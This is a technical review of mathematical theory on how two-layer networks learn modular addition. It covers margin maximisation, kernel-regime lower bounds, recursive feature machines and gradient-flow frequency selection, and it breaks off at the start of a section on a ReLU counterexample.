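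### Training with the matching norm

Morwani and colleagues tested the prediction by training a network of 500 neurons on the complete table for p = 71, using 40,000 steps of gradient descent. They penalised the L₂,₃ norm with λ = 10⁻⁴. The gradient becomes extremely small near the optimum, so they doubled the learning rate ten times, from 0.05 to 51.2.

The normalised margin rose towards the predicted maximum, which is 0.00046 for p = 71. The strongest frequency's share of a neuron's power varied at random at the start of training, but was almost exactly 1 for every neuron at the end. All 35 frequencies were present, each in roughly the same number of neurons. Edelman and colleagues also show the margin approaching its maximum for p = 23, which is 0.0026.

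The margin is stronger evidence than the shape of the weights that gradient descent came close to a global optimum in these runs. Many theories predict cosine weights, but only the global optima have a normalised margin of B.

Edelman and colleagues also trained a ReLU network on the same table with an ordinary L₂ penalty. Its neurons were periodic and covered all the frequencies about equally, but the strongest frequency's share in each neuron was around 0.9. They suspect that the kink in ReLU makes the weights less smooth. The odd multiples of the main frequency that He and colleagues found in the input weights of ReLU neurons would have this effect. The L₂ norm is the matching one for ReLU, so the argument still reduces maximising the average margin to finding the best single neuron. But ReLU does not turn the sum of its inputs into a simple product, so the calculation of that neuron no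 longer applies.

### Sums of more than two numbers

Li and colleagues extend the theorem to sums of S numbers. The activation is z^S, so the scores grow with the power S + 1 of the weights, and the matching norm combines the neurons through nᵢ^(S+1). The maximum normalised margin is

2 · S! / ((2S + 2)^((S+1)/2) · (p − 1) · p^((S−1)/2))

For S = 2, the numerator is 4 and the first factor in the denominator is 6^(3/2), or 14.70. Their ratio is 0.272, which is √(2/27), so the formula gives B.

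The best neuron again has one frequency, and its output phase is the sum of its S input phases. The advantage of a single frequency grows with S, because a frequency with a share s of the neuron's squared length contributes in proportion to s^((S+1)/2). A neuron that divides its squared length equally between two frequencies reaches 71% of the best contribution with two input numbers, 50% with three and 35% with four.

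The theorem requires a width of at least 2^(2S−2) · (p − 1), which for S = 2 is 4(p − 1), as before. The exponent comes from the construction. Expanding the cosine of the whole sum, including the candidate j, gives 2^S products, and each takes 2^(S−1) neurons. Li and colleagues say that their bound may not be the tightest. The balanced design with (S + 1) · 2^(S−1) neurons per frequency confirms this, since it too outputs a clean indicator and has only neurons of the best shape:

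| Numbers added | Width in the theorem | Width of the balanced design |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4(p − 1) | 3(p − 1) |
| 3 | 16(p − 1) | 8(p − 1) |
| 4 | 64(p − 1) | 20(p − 1) |
| 5 | 256(p − 1) | 48(p − 1) |

Li and colleagues trained networks with exactly the width in the theorem: 1,536 neurons for three numbers modulo 97, 2,944 for four modulo 47 and 5,632 for five modulo 23. In each case, the trained neurons had almost all their power at one frequency, and the network covered all the frequencies nearly evenly. For three and four numbers, they trained on only half the possible combinations, so single-frequency neurons also appeared outside the conditions of the theorem.

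They also use the required width as a measure of task complexity and connect it to grokking. In two-layer transformers, the delay before generalisation became less pronounced as the number of inputs, S, rose from two to five. But they also lowered the modulus, p, from 97 to 31, 11 and 5 to keep the datasets similar in size, and the number of possible combinations still varied from 3,125 to 29,791. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of S from that of p or the amount of data.

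The argument also covers some operations for which order matters. For permutations of up to five objects, Morwani and colleagues prove that each neuron's weights in an optimal network come from a single irreducible representation, a basic way of writing the permutations as matrices. The representation takes the place of a frequency. A network of 2,000 neurons trained on permutations of five objects approached the predicted margin. For some other groups, optimal networks omit some representations.

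### How much depends on the norm

He and colleagues describe the L₂,₃ penalty as non-standard. The theorem's conclusions for the squared activation do not automatically carry over to ordinary weight decay.

A neuron with half of its squared length at each of two frequencies can be split into two neurons, one for each frequency. The split leaves the sum of squares and the average margin unchanged but reduces the sum of cubes by 29%. It therefore reduces the network's L₂,₃ norm, which leaves room to increase the margin. It doesn't reduce the ordinary norm, so under that norm this part of the proof no longer favours single-frequency neurons. They may still be better because a neuron with two frequencies produces additional unwanted waves that other neurons have to cancel, but the theorem does not settle whether they are.

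The preference for all frequencies can even reverse. The table compares exact solutions for p = 97, with the normalised margin of the network with all frequencies set to 1. Every row except the last uses six balanced neurons per frequency:

| Network | Neurons | Margin, L₂,₃ norm | Margin, ordinary norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 only | 6 | 0.002 | 0.014 |
| Frequencies 1 and 10 | 12 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
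| The 24 frequencies that are squares modulo 97 | 144 | 0.90 | 1.27 |
| All 48 frequencies | 288 | 1 | 1 |
| Memorising network | 9,409 | 0.14 | 0.025 |

The 24 frequencies in the third row are those with a square root modulo 97. A classical formula for their cosine sum shows that every wrong answer scores at most 2.21 when the right one scores 24. Under the ordinary norm, this network's margin is 27% larger than that of the network with all the frequencies, so using every frequency equally is no longer optimal. The memorising network still has a much smaller margin.

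This may help to explain why McCracken and colleagues found fewer frequencies in networks with a second hidden layer or a trainable embedding. In a ReLU network, the scores grow as a power of the scale of the weights, and each additional layer of weights raises that power. The power is 2 with one hidden layer, which matches the ordinary norm, but it is higher with more layers, so the ordinary norm favours concentration, as it does for the squared activation. The argument is only heuristic, because all the neurons share an embedding and its contribution to the norm does not split between them.

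The theorem also does not cover networks with shared input weights. The bound B still holds for them, but neurons of the best shape produce spurious peaks at 2x and 2y, so the wrong answers cannot all tie and no such network reaches B.

### Global optima and the path of training

A theorem about global optima does not show that training finds one. Wei and colleagues prove that training does, but only for infinitely wide two-layer networks and a version of gradient descent with added noise. Their result also assumes that the output grows with the square of the weights, so it does not cover the squared activation, where the output grows with the cube of the weights.

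Morwani and colleagues cite related results for training without a penalty. Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li, and Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky, proved that once the loss of a homogeneous network is low enough, its weights tend towards a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. That direction need not give the global maximum, and these results use the ordinary Euclidean norm.

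The theorem also assumes that the network trains on the complete table. If some pairs are missing, the right answer no longer takes every possible value for each x. The terms u[x]² and v[y]² then affect the average margin, and the best neuron for the training data need not be a cosine. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why networks trained on part of the table generalise, or why they take so long to do so.

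### The average margin at the start of training

He and colleagues provide a partial link between the theorem and the path of training in their Remark 5.1. The cross-entropy loss on one pair is the logarithm of the sum of e^(score) over all candidates, minus the right score. If the weights are small, all the scores are close to zero, and that logarithm is approximately log p plus the average score. So

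loss ≈ log p − (right score − average of all p scores)

Averaged over the table, the bracket is (p − 1)/p times the average margin from the proof, because the average score here includes the right answer. The error in the approximation is about half the variance of the scores, or about 0.005 if the scores typically differ from their average by 0.1.

Gradient descent from small weights therefore begins by increasing the average margin, the same quantity that the proof maximises, using the standard loss without a penalty. The average margin is a sum over neurons, so each neuron at first changes independently of the others. Among neurons of a given length, those with a single frequency and aligned phases add most to this sum. Whether a particular neuron reaches that form depends on its starting weights and the training dynamics, because gradient descent follows the local slope and does not search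 all possible neurons.

The approximation doesn't capture how the neurons combine. A single neuron with all the network's weight has the same average margin as the complete solution, even though it gets only one in p input pairs right. Training favours correcting the other pairs only when the scores are large enough for the approximation to fail. The cross-entropy loss then depends increasingly on the pairs where the correct answer has the smallest lead, and each neuron's gradient depends on what the others already contribute to the scores.

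## Why fixed kernels fail and how much data is needed

The margin theorem does not cover grokking, in which a network trains on only part of the table. A leading explanation of the delay before it generalises starts from the fact that, early in training, wide networks behave like linear models whose features do not depend on the training answers. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *Why Do You Grok?* that such a model needs a large part of the table to reach a small squared error.

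### The kernel regime

Let θ be the list of all the weights and θ₀ their starting values. While θ is still close to θ₀, a first-order expansion gives the score of candidate j for the inputs x and y:

fⱼ(θ) ≈ fⱼ(θ₀) + ∇fⱼ(θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇fⱼ(θ₀) measures how strongly the score responds to each weight. It depends on x, y, j and the starting weights but not on the training answers, so the network is a linear model with fixed features. Gradient descent moves the weights along a combination of the gradients at the training examples. The change in any score is therefore a weighted sum of terms K(new example, training example), where K, the neural tangent kernel, is the dot product of the two gradients. The network stays in the kernel regime (or lazy regime) as long as K hardly changes.

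For the squared activation, the kernel has a simple form when the network is very wide and its starting weights are independent and symmetric around zero. Up to scale, the kernel between (x, y, j) and (x′, y′, j′) is

K = [j = j′] · (a + b[x = x′] + b[y = y′] + c[x = x′ and y = y′])

where a, b and c are positive constants and each square bracket is 1 if the statement holds and 0 if not. (Mohamadi and colleagues calculate one part of this kernel; the remaining part has the same form.) The kernel depends on whether two integers are equal, but not on how far apart they are.

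For a pair outside the training data, the last term is zero, so the score of candidate j is a constant plus a number that depends on x plus a number that depends on y. The scores of a purely linear network have the same form. The last term only helps the model memorise the training pairs one at a time.

This model does worse than guessing on held-out pairs. Every answer occurs once in each row and column of the table, so the right answer to a held-out pair appears nowhere else in that pair's row or column. Fitting the training data therefore lowers the right answer's score for that pair, while most wrong answers have appeared in the row or column and score higher. Even if only one pair is held out, kernel regression (the exact fit with the smallest change in the weights) gives the right answer the lowest score of all p candidates. The same effect may explain why the networks that Gu and colleagues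 trained on random Latin squares did worse than guessing on held-out pairs.

### The symmetry step

The theorem of Mohamadi and colleagues applies beyond this kernel to any method that fixes its kernel, possibly at random, before using the data and treats all relabellings of the integers alike.

Relabelling the data means replacing x, y and j throughout with σ₁(x), σ₂(y) and σ₃(j), where σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ are permutations of the integers 0 to p − 1. All one-hot vectors are equally far apart, so relabelling does not change the geometry of the inputs. The starting weights are independent draws from one distribution, so reordering the entries of u, v and w gives an equally likely set of starting weights. Each gradient step preserves the correspondence between the original and relabelled networks. Training on relabelled data is therefore exactly as hard as training on the original data, and the expected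 error on addition equals the average error over all the scrambled tables σ₁(x) + σ₂(y) = σ₃(j).

This symmetry does not by itself prevent learning. It holds throughout training, with gradient descent or Adam, yet Gu and colleagues' networks generalised on shuffled addition tables. A kernel method fails because it has to use the same features for every shuffled table.

### The counting step

A table can be written as a list of p³ numbers, one for each triple (x, y, j), with a 1 where j is the right answer and a 0 elsewhere. The list contains p² ones, so its squared length is p². The average over all scrambled tables has 1/p in every position, and its direction accounts for p of the squared length. The remaining p² − p is spread evenly, on average, over (p − 1)³ perpendicular directions, which gives p/(p − 1)² for each.

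After training on n triples, a kernel predictor is a weighted sum of n functions, one for each training triple. The answers affect the weights in this sum but not the functions. The predictor therefore lies in a space of at most n dimensions, which captures at most np/(p − 1)² of the remaining squared length on average. Summed over all triples, the expected squared error is at least

p² − p − np/(p − 1)²

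A predictor that always outputs zero has an error of p². To do much better, the kernel method needs n to be a sizeable fraction of p³. This limit does not apply to a network outside the kernel regime, because its features change in response to the answers.

### Regression and classification

Mohamadi and colleagues state the result for two versions of the task. In the regression version, an example is a triple (x, y, j), and the target is p if j is the right answer and 0 otherwise. There is a constant C such that with fewer than Cp³ triples, the expected squared error is at least half that of the all-zero predictor. In the classification version, an example is a pair (x, y) with its answer, which provides as much information as p triples, so the corresponding limit is Cp² pairs.

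Both theorems concern squared error, even in the classification version, where the networks train with cross-entropy. A network can have a large squared error and still reach perfect accuracy, as Doshi and colleagues showed with polynomial networks. Mohamadi and colleagues conjecture that a similar limit holds for accuracy but do not prove it. The condition in the theorems is also necessary but not sufficient. For the wide-network kernel above, even training on all but one pair in the table is not enough.

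The kernel regime can explain the first phase of grokking only if it also lets the network fit its training data. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that it does if the number of neurons is of order n/p, up to a logarithmic factor. The constants are large, so for half of all triples with p = 97, their theorem guarantees a fit at about 2.7 million neurons. Below about 1,570 neurons, the kernel cannot fit some labellings.

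### Small weights and fewer examples

The positive results apply to networks with a squared activation that fit the training data without large weights. Mohamadi and colleagues measure the size of the weights by the largest one, because other researchers have shown that AdamW implicitly limits it.

For regression, suppose that a network has N ≥ 8p neurons and zero training error, and that its largest weight R is within a constant factor of the smallest possible. With high probability, its squared error on all triples, divided by that of the all-zero predictor, is then at most of order

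(p²/n) · log³ n

The error therefore becomes small once n is well above p², ignoring logarithmic factors, and p² is only about 1/p of all triples.

The proof combines the closed-form weights with a general bound on the squared error. It grows with (NR³)², and no score can exceed 4NR³. The bound is useful only if exact networks exist for which NR³ does not grow too quickly with p. Cosine weights give such networks, using eight neurons for each of p frequencies. The output is a positive multiple of the indicator function and no weight is above 1, so NR³ is at most 8p. Replacing each neuron with m copies, with weights scaled by m^(−1/3), widens the network without changing its output or NR³. (The printed derivation subtracts the product of sines where it should add it.) A network that memorises half the table for p = 97 with two neurons per pair needs weights about ten times as large as those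 of the cosine network of the same width.

The bound covers every network that fits the data with small weights, whether or not its weights are cosines. In a footnote, Mohamadi and colleagues remark that, in their experience, gradient descent did not seem to find Gromov's solution.

For classification, the width must be at least 8p and at most a constant multiple of p, and the margin on the training data, after the largest weight has been scaled to 1, must be of order p. The cosine weights again show that such a margin is possible. Apart from logarithms, the error rate on all pairs is then at most of order

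√(p^(5/3)/n)

so the number of pairs needed grows like p^(5/3), a fraction p^(−1/3) of the table. Here the upper bound concerns the error rate and the lower bound squared error, so only the regression results compare fixed kernels and small-weight networks by the same measure.

### What the bounds come to for p = 97

The lower bound has an explicit constant, but the upper bounds do not. The last row of the table sets their constants to 1, keeps the logarithm for regression and ignores it for classification:

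| | Regression | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Complete data | 912,673 triples | 9,409 pairs |
| Fixed kernel: at least half the all-zero error remains up to | about 438,000 triples | about 4,500 pairs |
| Small weights: scale of the upper bound | p² = 9,409 triples | p^(5/3) ≈ 2,048 pairs |
| Upper bound when n equals the size of the complete data | 27 times the all-zero error | error rate of 47% |

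The lower bound is informative for p = 97, where a fixed kernel trained on 48% of the table still has at least half the error of predicting all zeros. The upper bounds guarantee almost nothing at this size. Even if their constant were 1, p would have to exceed 8 million for training on half the table to guarantee an error rate below 10%. The figure of 2,048 pairs describes how the data requirement grows with p and does not predict when a particular network will generalise.

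The exponent 5/3 may also be too high. In the regression version, order p² triples suffice, ignoring logarithmic factors, and they provide as much information as p pairs. Huang and Li's bound of order dp for networks of width d also covers the squared activation. At width 8p, this bound exceeds the size of the table, so it is uninformative. At a fixed width, it is of order p, and three squared neurons can solve the task, but gradient descent may not find a network this small that fits the data. Their lower bound is also of order p, because a learner that treats all answers alike cannot distinguish two answers that are both missing from its training data.

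### When trained networks leave the kernel regime

Mohamadi and colleagues tracked the tangent kernel during training, usually approximating it by the kernel of a single output. In both versions of the task, the kernel changed far more after the network had fitted the training data than before. The kernel of a one-layer transformer trained on 2p^(5/3) pairs also changed negligibly until the transformer had fitted its training set.

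They also varied the size of the starting weights. A network with very small weights has to enlarge them considerably before it can fit anything, which takes it out of the kernel regime. As expected, small starting weights shortened the delay between fitting and generalising, and sufficiently small ones removed it. But training was slower overall, so the network did not generalise sooner.

The kernel measurements are weaker evidence than the experiment with starting weights, because the plots show the absolute change in the kernel, which also increases when the weights grow without the features changing. Doubling every weight of a network with a squared activation multiplies its tangent kernel by 16 without changing the shape of its features. With cross-entropy loss, the weights can keep growing long after the network has fitted its training data.

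The test of the exponent is not very precise either. Mohamadi and colleagues trained networks for six moduli from 113 to 613, with training sets of 2p^(3/2), 3p^(3/2), 4p^(3/2) and 2p^(5/3) pairs, and concluded that the results support p^(5/3). Over that range, p^(5/3) grows 17-fold and p^(3/2) grows 13-fold, which is a small difference to detect with four training set sizes. However, the upper bounds require that the largest weight not grow with p, and it did not when training included a very small penalty on it.

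### Lazy-to-rich training and phase transitions

These results fill a gap in an existing theory of grokking. According to Mohamadi and colleagues, Kaifeng Lyu and co-authors proved that grokking can arise when gradient descent first behaves like a kernel method and later follows a different bias, such as one towards small weights or large margins. Tanishq Kumar and co-authors proposed that grokking is the transition from this kernel-like, or "lazy", phase to a "rich" one, in which the features change. In their account, the training set must be large enough for generalisation to be possible but not so large that it is easy from the start. They tested the idea on modular addition by rescaling the network's output, which roughly controls how quickly the features change.

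The symmetry argument explains why so many different architectures fail on modular addition in the lazy phase, which neither earlier account did. It can do so because it depends on the task and the one-hot inputs, not on the details of the kernel. The upper bounds show that a network in the rich phase can generalise from fewer examples. Neither the argument nor the bounds predict how long the transition takes, which depends on training dynamics and weight decay.

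*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) uses statistical physics to describe the change. It studies Gromov's network after noisy gradient descent with weight decay has reached equilibrium, and varies the amount of data, the noise or the width instead of the training time. In the limit of a wide network, each neuron's input weights follow the same probability distribution. A number Φ measures how far a neuron's weights have moved towards a feature of the task, and the probability of a given Φ is proportional to e^(−dS(Φ)). Because d is large, almost all neurons have values of Φ close to where S is lowest.

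With little data, S has a single lowest minimum, at Φ = 0, and the neurons fluctuate around it without specialising. As the amount of data increases, other minima away from zero become just as low. Some neurons then move to them while the rest stay near zero, much as water droplets form in vapour. With still more data, all the neurons specialise. The transition is first-order because the new minima are already far from zero when this happens, so a neuron has to jump to them instead of moving gradually.

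Rubin and colleagues differ from the lazy-to-rich account on what happens before the transition. In their account, the kernel already adapts smoothly to the task while the neurons remain unspecialised, so it is not strictly fixed in this early phase. For modular addition, their theory reduces to one equation in one unknown and gives the point where the transition occurs. But it replaces sums over the training examples with integrals, which removes the gap between training and test performance. The theory therefore describes how neurons specialise but not delayed generalisation, although they report similar specialisation on finite training sets where the gap is present.

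### Kernel machines that learn their features

If the obstacle is that the kernel cannot respond to the answers, a kernel method that updates its kernel from them should be able to learn addition. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, tested this with recursive feature machines, which have no hidden neurons and do not use gradient descent. Each input pair is a vector z of length 2p, made up of the two one-hot vectors. The algorithm repeats three steps:

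1. Fit the training data exactly by kernel regression. One choice of kernel is (zᵀMz′)², where M starts as the identity matrix.
2. Calculate the gradient of the fitted scores with respect to the input at each training pair, multiply it by its own transpose, and average the resulting matrices.
3. Use the square root of this average as the new M.

In the first round, zᵀz′ counts how many of the two inputs match. The kernel is therefore [x = x′] + [y = y′] + 2[x = x′ and y = y′], which has the same form as the tangent kernel above, with a = 0. It should do worse than guessing on held-out pairs, and for p = 61 test accuracy was close to zero. Accuracy stayed there for about eight rounds and then rose sharply to 100%. Training error was zero in every round, so grokking in this experiment came entirely from the changing features.

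The learned block of M that links the two inputs became nearly circulant, meaning its entries are constant along diagonals that wrap around the edges. (Mallinar and colleagues also use the term for blocks that are constant along the opposite diagonals.) The Fourier transform turns a circulant matrix into a diagonal one, so its basic components are the same waves as in the closed-form weights. For multiplication, the pattern appeared once the integers were ordered by their discrete logarithms. Mallinar and colleagues also prove that kernel regression on the complete table, with a suitable circulant matrix for each candidate, carries out the exact Fourier calculation, but they only conjecture that this explains generalisation from part of the table.

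A fixed kernel can still succeed. Mallinar and colleagues filled the linking block with random numbers arranged in the circulant pattern, used the matrix to transform the inputs, and trained an ordinary Gaussian kernel machine on the result. It generalised, and did better than the machines that had to learn their features. This does not contradict the lower bound, because the circulant pattern depends on the true order of the integers, so the kernel no longer treats all relabellings alike. Mallinar and colleagues supplied the cyclic order themselves, whereas a recursive feature machine has to extract it from the training answers. The obstacle is therefore a fixed kernel that contains no information about the cyclic order, rather than fixed features in general.

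The same transformation also helped neural networks. Networks with a squared activation were trained on 17.5% of the table for p = 61, or about 650 pairs. When their inputs were first transformed by a random circulant matrix, they reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred passes through the data. With ordinary one-hot inputs, they had not reached 100% after 3,000 passes.

The features of the recursive machines also changed more gradually than their accuracy. The linking block's distance from an exact circulant matrix fell almost linearly over the first ten rounds, while test accuracy and test error barely changed for most of those rounds. Accuracy can therefore rise suddenly during training without an equally sudden change in the features.

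## How gradient descent gives a neuron one frequency

A neuron with random starting weights contains some of every frequency, but after training most neurons contain almost only one. According to He et al., several frequencies grow inside each neuron, but one grows so much faster that the others become negligible. Their analysis assumes a squared activation, shared input weights, the complete table and very small starting weights.

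### Why neurons and frequencies evolve separately

Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. It moves each weight downhill at a rate equal to the slope of the loss. For the cross-entropy loss on one pair, the slope with respect to the score of candidate j is the probability the network gives j, minus 1 if j is the right answer. When the weights are tiny, these probabilities are all close to 1/p, so each neuron at first changes independently of the others.

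Take one neuron with input weights u and output weights w, and let the loss be the sum over all pairs. Each pair with the answer j pushes w[j] up by its activation, and every pair pushes it down by 1/p of its activation:

dw[j]/dt = Σ (u[x] + u[y])² over pairs with x + y = j, minus (1/p) Σ (u[x] + u[y])² over all pairs

Now write u as a sum of waves with amplitudes αₖ and phases φₖ, and w as a sum of waves with amplitudes βₖ and phases ψₖ. As in the calculation of the average margin, the squares u[x]² and u[y]² and the products of different frequencies drop out, which leaves

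dw[j]/dt = p Σₖ αₖ² cos(ωₖj + 2φₖ), where ωₖ = 2πk/p

The same steps for the input weights give

du[x]/dt = 2p Σₖ αₖβₖ cos(ωₖx + ψₖ − φₖ)

The change at frequency k depends only on the amplitudes and phases at that frequency. For p = 23, a neuron therefore behaves like 11 independent systems of four numbers each. The constants in u and w do not change.

### The equations for one frequency

For a single frequency, we can drop the index k and combine each amplitude and phase into a complex number, A = αe^(iφ) and B = βe^(iψ). The two equations become

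dA/dt = 2pBĀ and dB/dt = pA²

where the bar reverses the sign of the phase. Let D = 2φ − ψ be the phase mismatch, which is zero when the phases are aligned. Separating lengths from angles gives

dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt = pα² cos D

dφ/dt = −2pβ sin D

dψ/dt = (pα²/β) sin D

Twice the third equation minus the fourth is the equation for the mismatch:

dD/dt = −p(4β + α²/β) sin D

The plus sign in this bracket is correct. He and colleagues use it in their appendix, but their main text has a minus sign, 4β − α²/β. The two phases turn in opposite directions, so their effects on D add. With a minus sign, a neuron whose α was more than twice its β would turn away from alignment.

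The product A²B̄ = α²βe^(iD) changes at the rate p(4α²β² + α⁴), which is real and positive, so it moves straight to the right in the complex plane. Its imaginary part, α²β sin D, stays constant, while its real part, α²β cos D, grows, so the angle D must shrink towards zero. The real part is, up to a constant factor, the frequency's contribution to the average margin.

A second quantity also stays constant. Both α² and 2β² change at the rate 4pα²β cos D, so their difference is fixed. Suppose that both amplitudes start at the same small value κ, and let R = β/κ be the growth of the output amplitude. Then α² = κ²(2R² − 1), and the constant imaginary part gives

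sin D = sin D₀ / (R(2R² − 1))

where D₀ is the mismatch at the start. For D₀ = 90°, sin D₀ is 1, and the values are:

| Growth of β | Growth of α | sin D | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 90° |
| 1.5 | 1.87 | 1/5.25 ≈ 0.19 | 11° |
| 2 | 2.65 | 1/14 ≈ 0.07 | 4.1° |
| 3 | 4.12 | 1/51 ≈ 0.02 | 1.1° |

The phases are almost aligned by the time the output amplitude has grown by half. At that point the weights are still nearly as small as at the start, so the approximation still holds.

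If the mismatch D starts above 90°, cos D is negative and the amplitudes shrink at first. For D₀ = 150°, α has fallen to 0.75κ and β to 0.88κ when D passes 90°. The amplitudes then grow back through the same values, and both are back at κ when D reaches 30°. From there, the frequency develops as if it had started at 30°, so starting at 150° only delays it. A mismatch of exactly 180° stays there, but any deviation, however small, makes it start to shrink.

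### The race between frequencies

Good alignment makes cos D large, which speeds up the growth of the amplitudes, and large amplitudes turn the phases faster. Once a frequency is aligned and has grown well beyond its starting size, dβ/dt is close to 2pβ². Doubling β then quadruples its growth, and the equations reach infinity in a finite time. A real network leaves the small-weight regime before that, but the time to infinity is a convenient way to compare frequencies. For equal starting amplitudes, solving the equations numerically gives these times in units of 1/(pκ):

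| Mismatch at the start | 0° | 30° | 60° | 90° | 120° | 150° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to infinity | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.23 |

With p = 23 and random phases, the two smallest of the 11 mismatches are on average 15° and 30° in absolute value. Their times differ by only about 0.009, so the frequency with the smallest mismatch has to grow roughly 500-fold before it is ten times as large as the second. For a network of 512 neurons, the approximation requires weights well below 512^(−1/3), or 0.125. For the phases alone to decide between two such close frequencies, κ would need to be well below 0.0003.

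With ordinary random weights, the amplitudes differ too, and they matter more than the misalignment. Doubling both amplitudes of a frequency halves the time it needs. A frequency that starts 60° out of alignment but has 20% larger amplitudes needs 0.56 units of time, so it wins over a perfectly aligned one, which needs 0.62. In simulations from fully random starting weights, He and colleagues found that the winning frequency typically combined a relatively large amplitude with a small mismatch. They call a frequency's starting amplitudes and mismatch its "lottery ticket".

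He and colleagues add in a web post that the random initialisation alone determines the final network, which is true of any network trained by deterministic gradient descent on a fixed dataset. The useful result is that two amplitudes and one angle per frequency are enough to predict which frequency the neuron ends up with.

### The theorems and their assumptions

The formal results all concern gradient flow on the complete table with a squared activation, and each makes a further assumption about the starting weights.

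Theorem 5.2 assumes that each neuron starts with only one frequency and that all amplitudes equal κ. Under these assumptions, the other frequencies remain negligible compared with κ as long as the weights stay within a constant factor of their starting size. The theorem accounts for the errors of the small-weight approximation and requires κ to be much smaller than M^(−1/3), where M is the number of neurons. The printed statement bounds the smallest value of the other frequencies over time, which is trivially zero because they start at zero, but the proof bounds the largest. In an experiment with p = 23, 512 neurons and κ = 0.02, each neuron kept its initial frequency throughout training.

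Theorem 5.3 assumes the same starting weights but ignores the approximation errors. Under these assumptions, D tends to zero, and it falls within any fixed tolerance of zero in a time of order 1/(pκ).

The race itself is the subject of Corollary 6.1. Here each neuron contains every frequency, all with the same amplitude κ but with random phases, and the proof again drops the approximation errors. The frequency with the smallest initial mismatch wins, with a probability that tends to 1 as p grows. (The main text defines the size of the mismatch as the larger of D and 2π − D. It should be the smaller, as in the appendix.)

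The proof compares two frequencies within the same neuron. The better-aligned one grows faster, and its larger amplitude then makes its misalignment shrink faster, so the other never overtakes it. He et al. bound the time until the winning frequency dominates by a multiple of log p/(pκ), but the equations give a shorter time. If the winning frequency starts less than 90° out of alignment, its amplitude reaches infinity within 0.76/(pκ), while the runner-up's is still finite.

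None of these theorems covers random starting amplitudes, although the simulations do. For ReLU, the frequencies no longer evolve separately, so the theory is weaker. He et al. calculate the gradient for a neuron that already has a single frequency, in the limit of large p. If the neuron's phases are aligned, the part of the gradient at that frequency rescales the weights without changing the phases. The gradient also pushes the neuron towards multiples of its frequency, with a strength that falls off roughly as the inverse square of the multiple.

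### Where the Fourier basis comes from

Wang and colleagues object that the analysis by He and colleagues presupposes the Fourier basis. It splits the weights into waves from the outset because earlier researchers had found waves in trained networks. The split is mathematically harmless, since any list of p numbers is a sum of waves, but it does not explain why this basis in particular separates the equations.

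Wang and colleagues derive the basis from the training data using probability signatures, which are conditional probabilities that can be computed from the dataset before training. Examples are the probability of the answer z given the first input x, and the joint probability of y and z given x. They expand the gradient for small weights and a smooth activation, and find that the leading terms depend on the data only through these signatures.

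On the complete table, every answer is equally likely for a given x, so the signature for z alone carries no information and its terms cancel. The joint signature remains. For a neuron with separate input weights, it gives

du[x]/dt ≈ C · (average over y of v[y]w[x + y] − average of v × average of w) − λu[x]

where λ is the strength of the weight decay and C is a constant, assumed positive, that depends on the curvature of the activation.

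For a fixed x, the joint signature is a matrix with 1/p wherever z = x + y and zeros elsewhere, which is a cyclic shift by x places scaled by 1/p. A vector f is an eigenvector of the shift by one place if shifting only multiplies it by a number c, so that f[y + 1] = c · f[y]. After p shifts the vector is back where it started, so c^p = 1, and f must be a complex wave. Every other shift repeats the shift by one place, so all the shifts share these eigenvectors. The p possible values of c are all different, so the waves are the only basis, up to rescaling, that makes all the shifts diagonal.

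In this basis the equations separate. If U, V and W are the complex coefficients of u, v and w at one non-zero frequency, then

dU/dt = CWV̄ − λU

dV/dt = CWŪ − λV

dW/dt = CUV − λW

These equations correspond to those for A and B. Without weight decay, the product UVW̄ also moves in a straight line to the right in the complex plane, so φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ tends to zero, which is phase alignment for separate input weights.

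The derivation resolves the objection for the leading terms of the gradient. It also applies to tasks where we don't know in advance that the answer involves cosines. Wang and colleagues use it for XOR, which compares two binary numbers digit by digit, and report that the predicted frequency appeared in experiments. In that task, flips of binary digits replace the cyclic shifts, and the eigenvectors shared by all the flips contain only the values 1 and −1, up to scale.

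### Weight decay as a threshold

Weight decay adds a condition for growth. In the simplest case, U, V and W all equal a positive number a, and the equations reduce to da/dt = Ca² − λa. The frequency grows if a exceeds λ/C and dies away if a is below it.

In general, we can multiply all three coefficients by e^(λt), which removes the decay terms. The result is the system without weight decay and with C = 1, but with time measured on a clock that slows down:

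s = (C/λ)(1 − e^(−λt))

This clock never passes C/λ, so a frequency can take off only if its time to infinity in the system without decay is less than C/λ. Proposition 2 of Wang and colleagues states that if at least one frequency meets this condition, the one with the shortest time becomes dominant and its phases align. All the frequencies in a neuron share this clock, so weight decay does not change their order. It prevents a frequency from taking off only in neurons whose initial values make every frequency too slow to meet the condition.

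Wang and colleagues trained networks with GELU activation on 80% of the table and replaced the labels of 10% of the training examples with random numbers. Without weight decay, the network fitted the clean and corrupted examples perfectly but got none of the held-out pairs right. With a weight decay of λ = 0.0001, accuracy was close to 100% on all three sets. With λ = 0.0005, the network still generalised but no longer reproduced the corrupted labels, and with λ = 0.001 training failed to converge.

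The norms of individual neurons are also consistent with a threshold. Most neurons shrank towards zero, and the few that grew were all relatively close to a single frequency. Nearly all of their growth came from the clean examples. These results support a filter of some kind, but accuracy at four settings is not enough to confirm that the cut-off is C/λ.

Theorem 2 covers missing pairs and random labels, both of which disturb the cyclic shifts. If a fraction q of the training labels is random, the term that selects frequencies is multiplied by 1 − q, and sampling adds an error with mean zero. The linear part of the activation adds a term to the bound on this error that is proportional to the weights, whereas the selecting term is proportional to their square. With GELU and very small weights, the error can therefore be larger than the selecting term. The squared activation avoids this problem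 because it has no linear part.

The same linear part helps to explain why, early in training, the loss can fall faster on the corrupted examples than on the clean ones, even though random labels follow no rule. In the clean table, no two examples with the same x have the same answer. With random labels, some do, and the network can then lower the loss on two examples at once by changing weights they share. Wang and colleagues attribute the faster start to these shared answers.

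### A ReLU neuron that keeps every frequency

Memana's counterexample refutes the conjecture that an initially active neuron almost surely ends up with a single frequency. It uses a single ReLU neuron with separate input weights, trained by gradient flow on the complete table without weight decay, for primes p ≥ 5.

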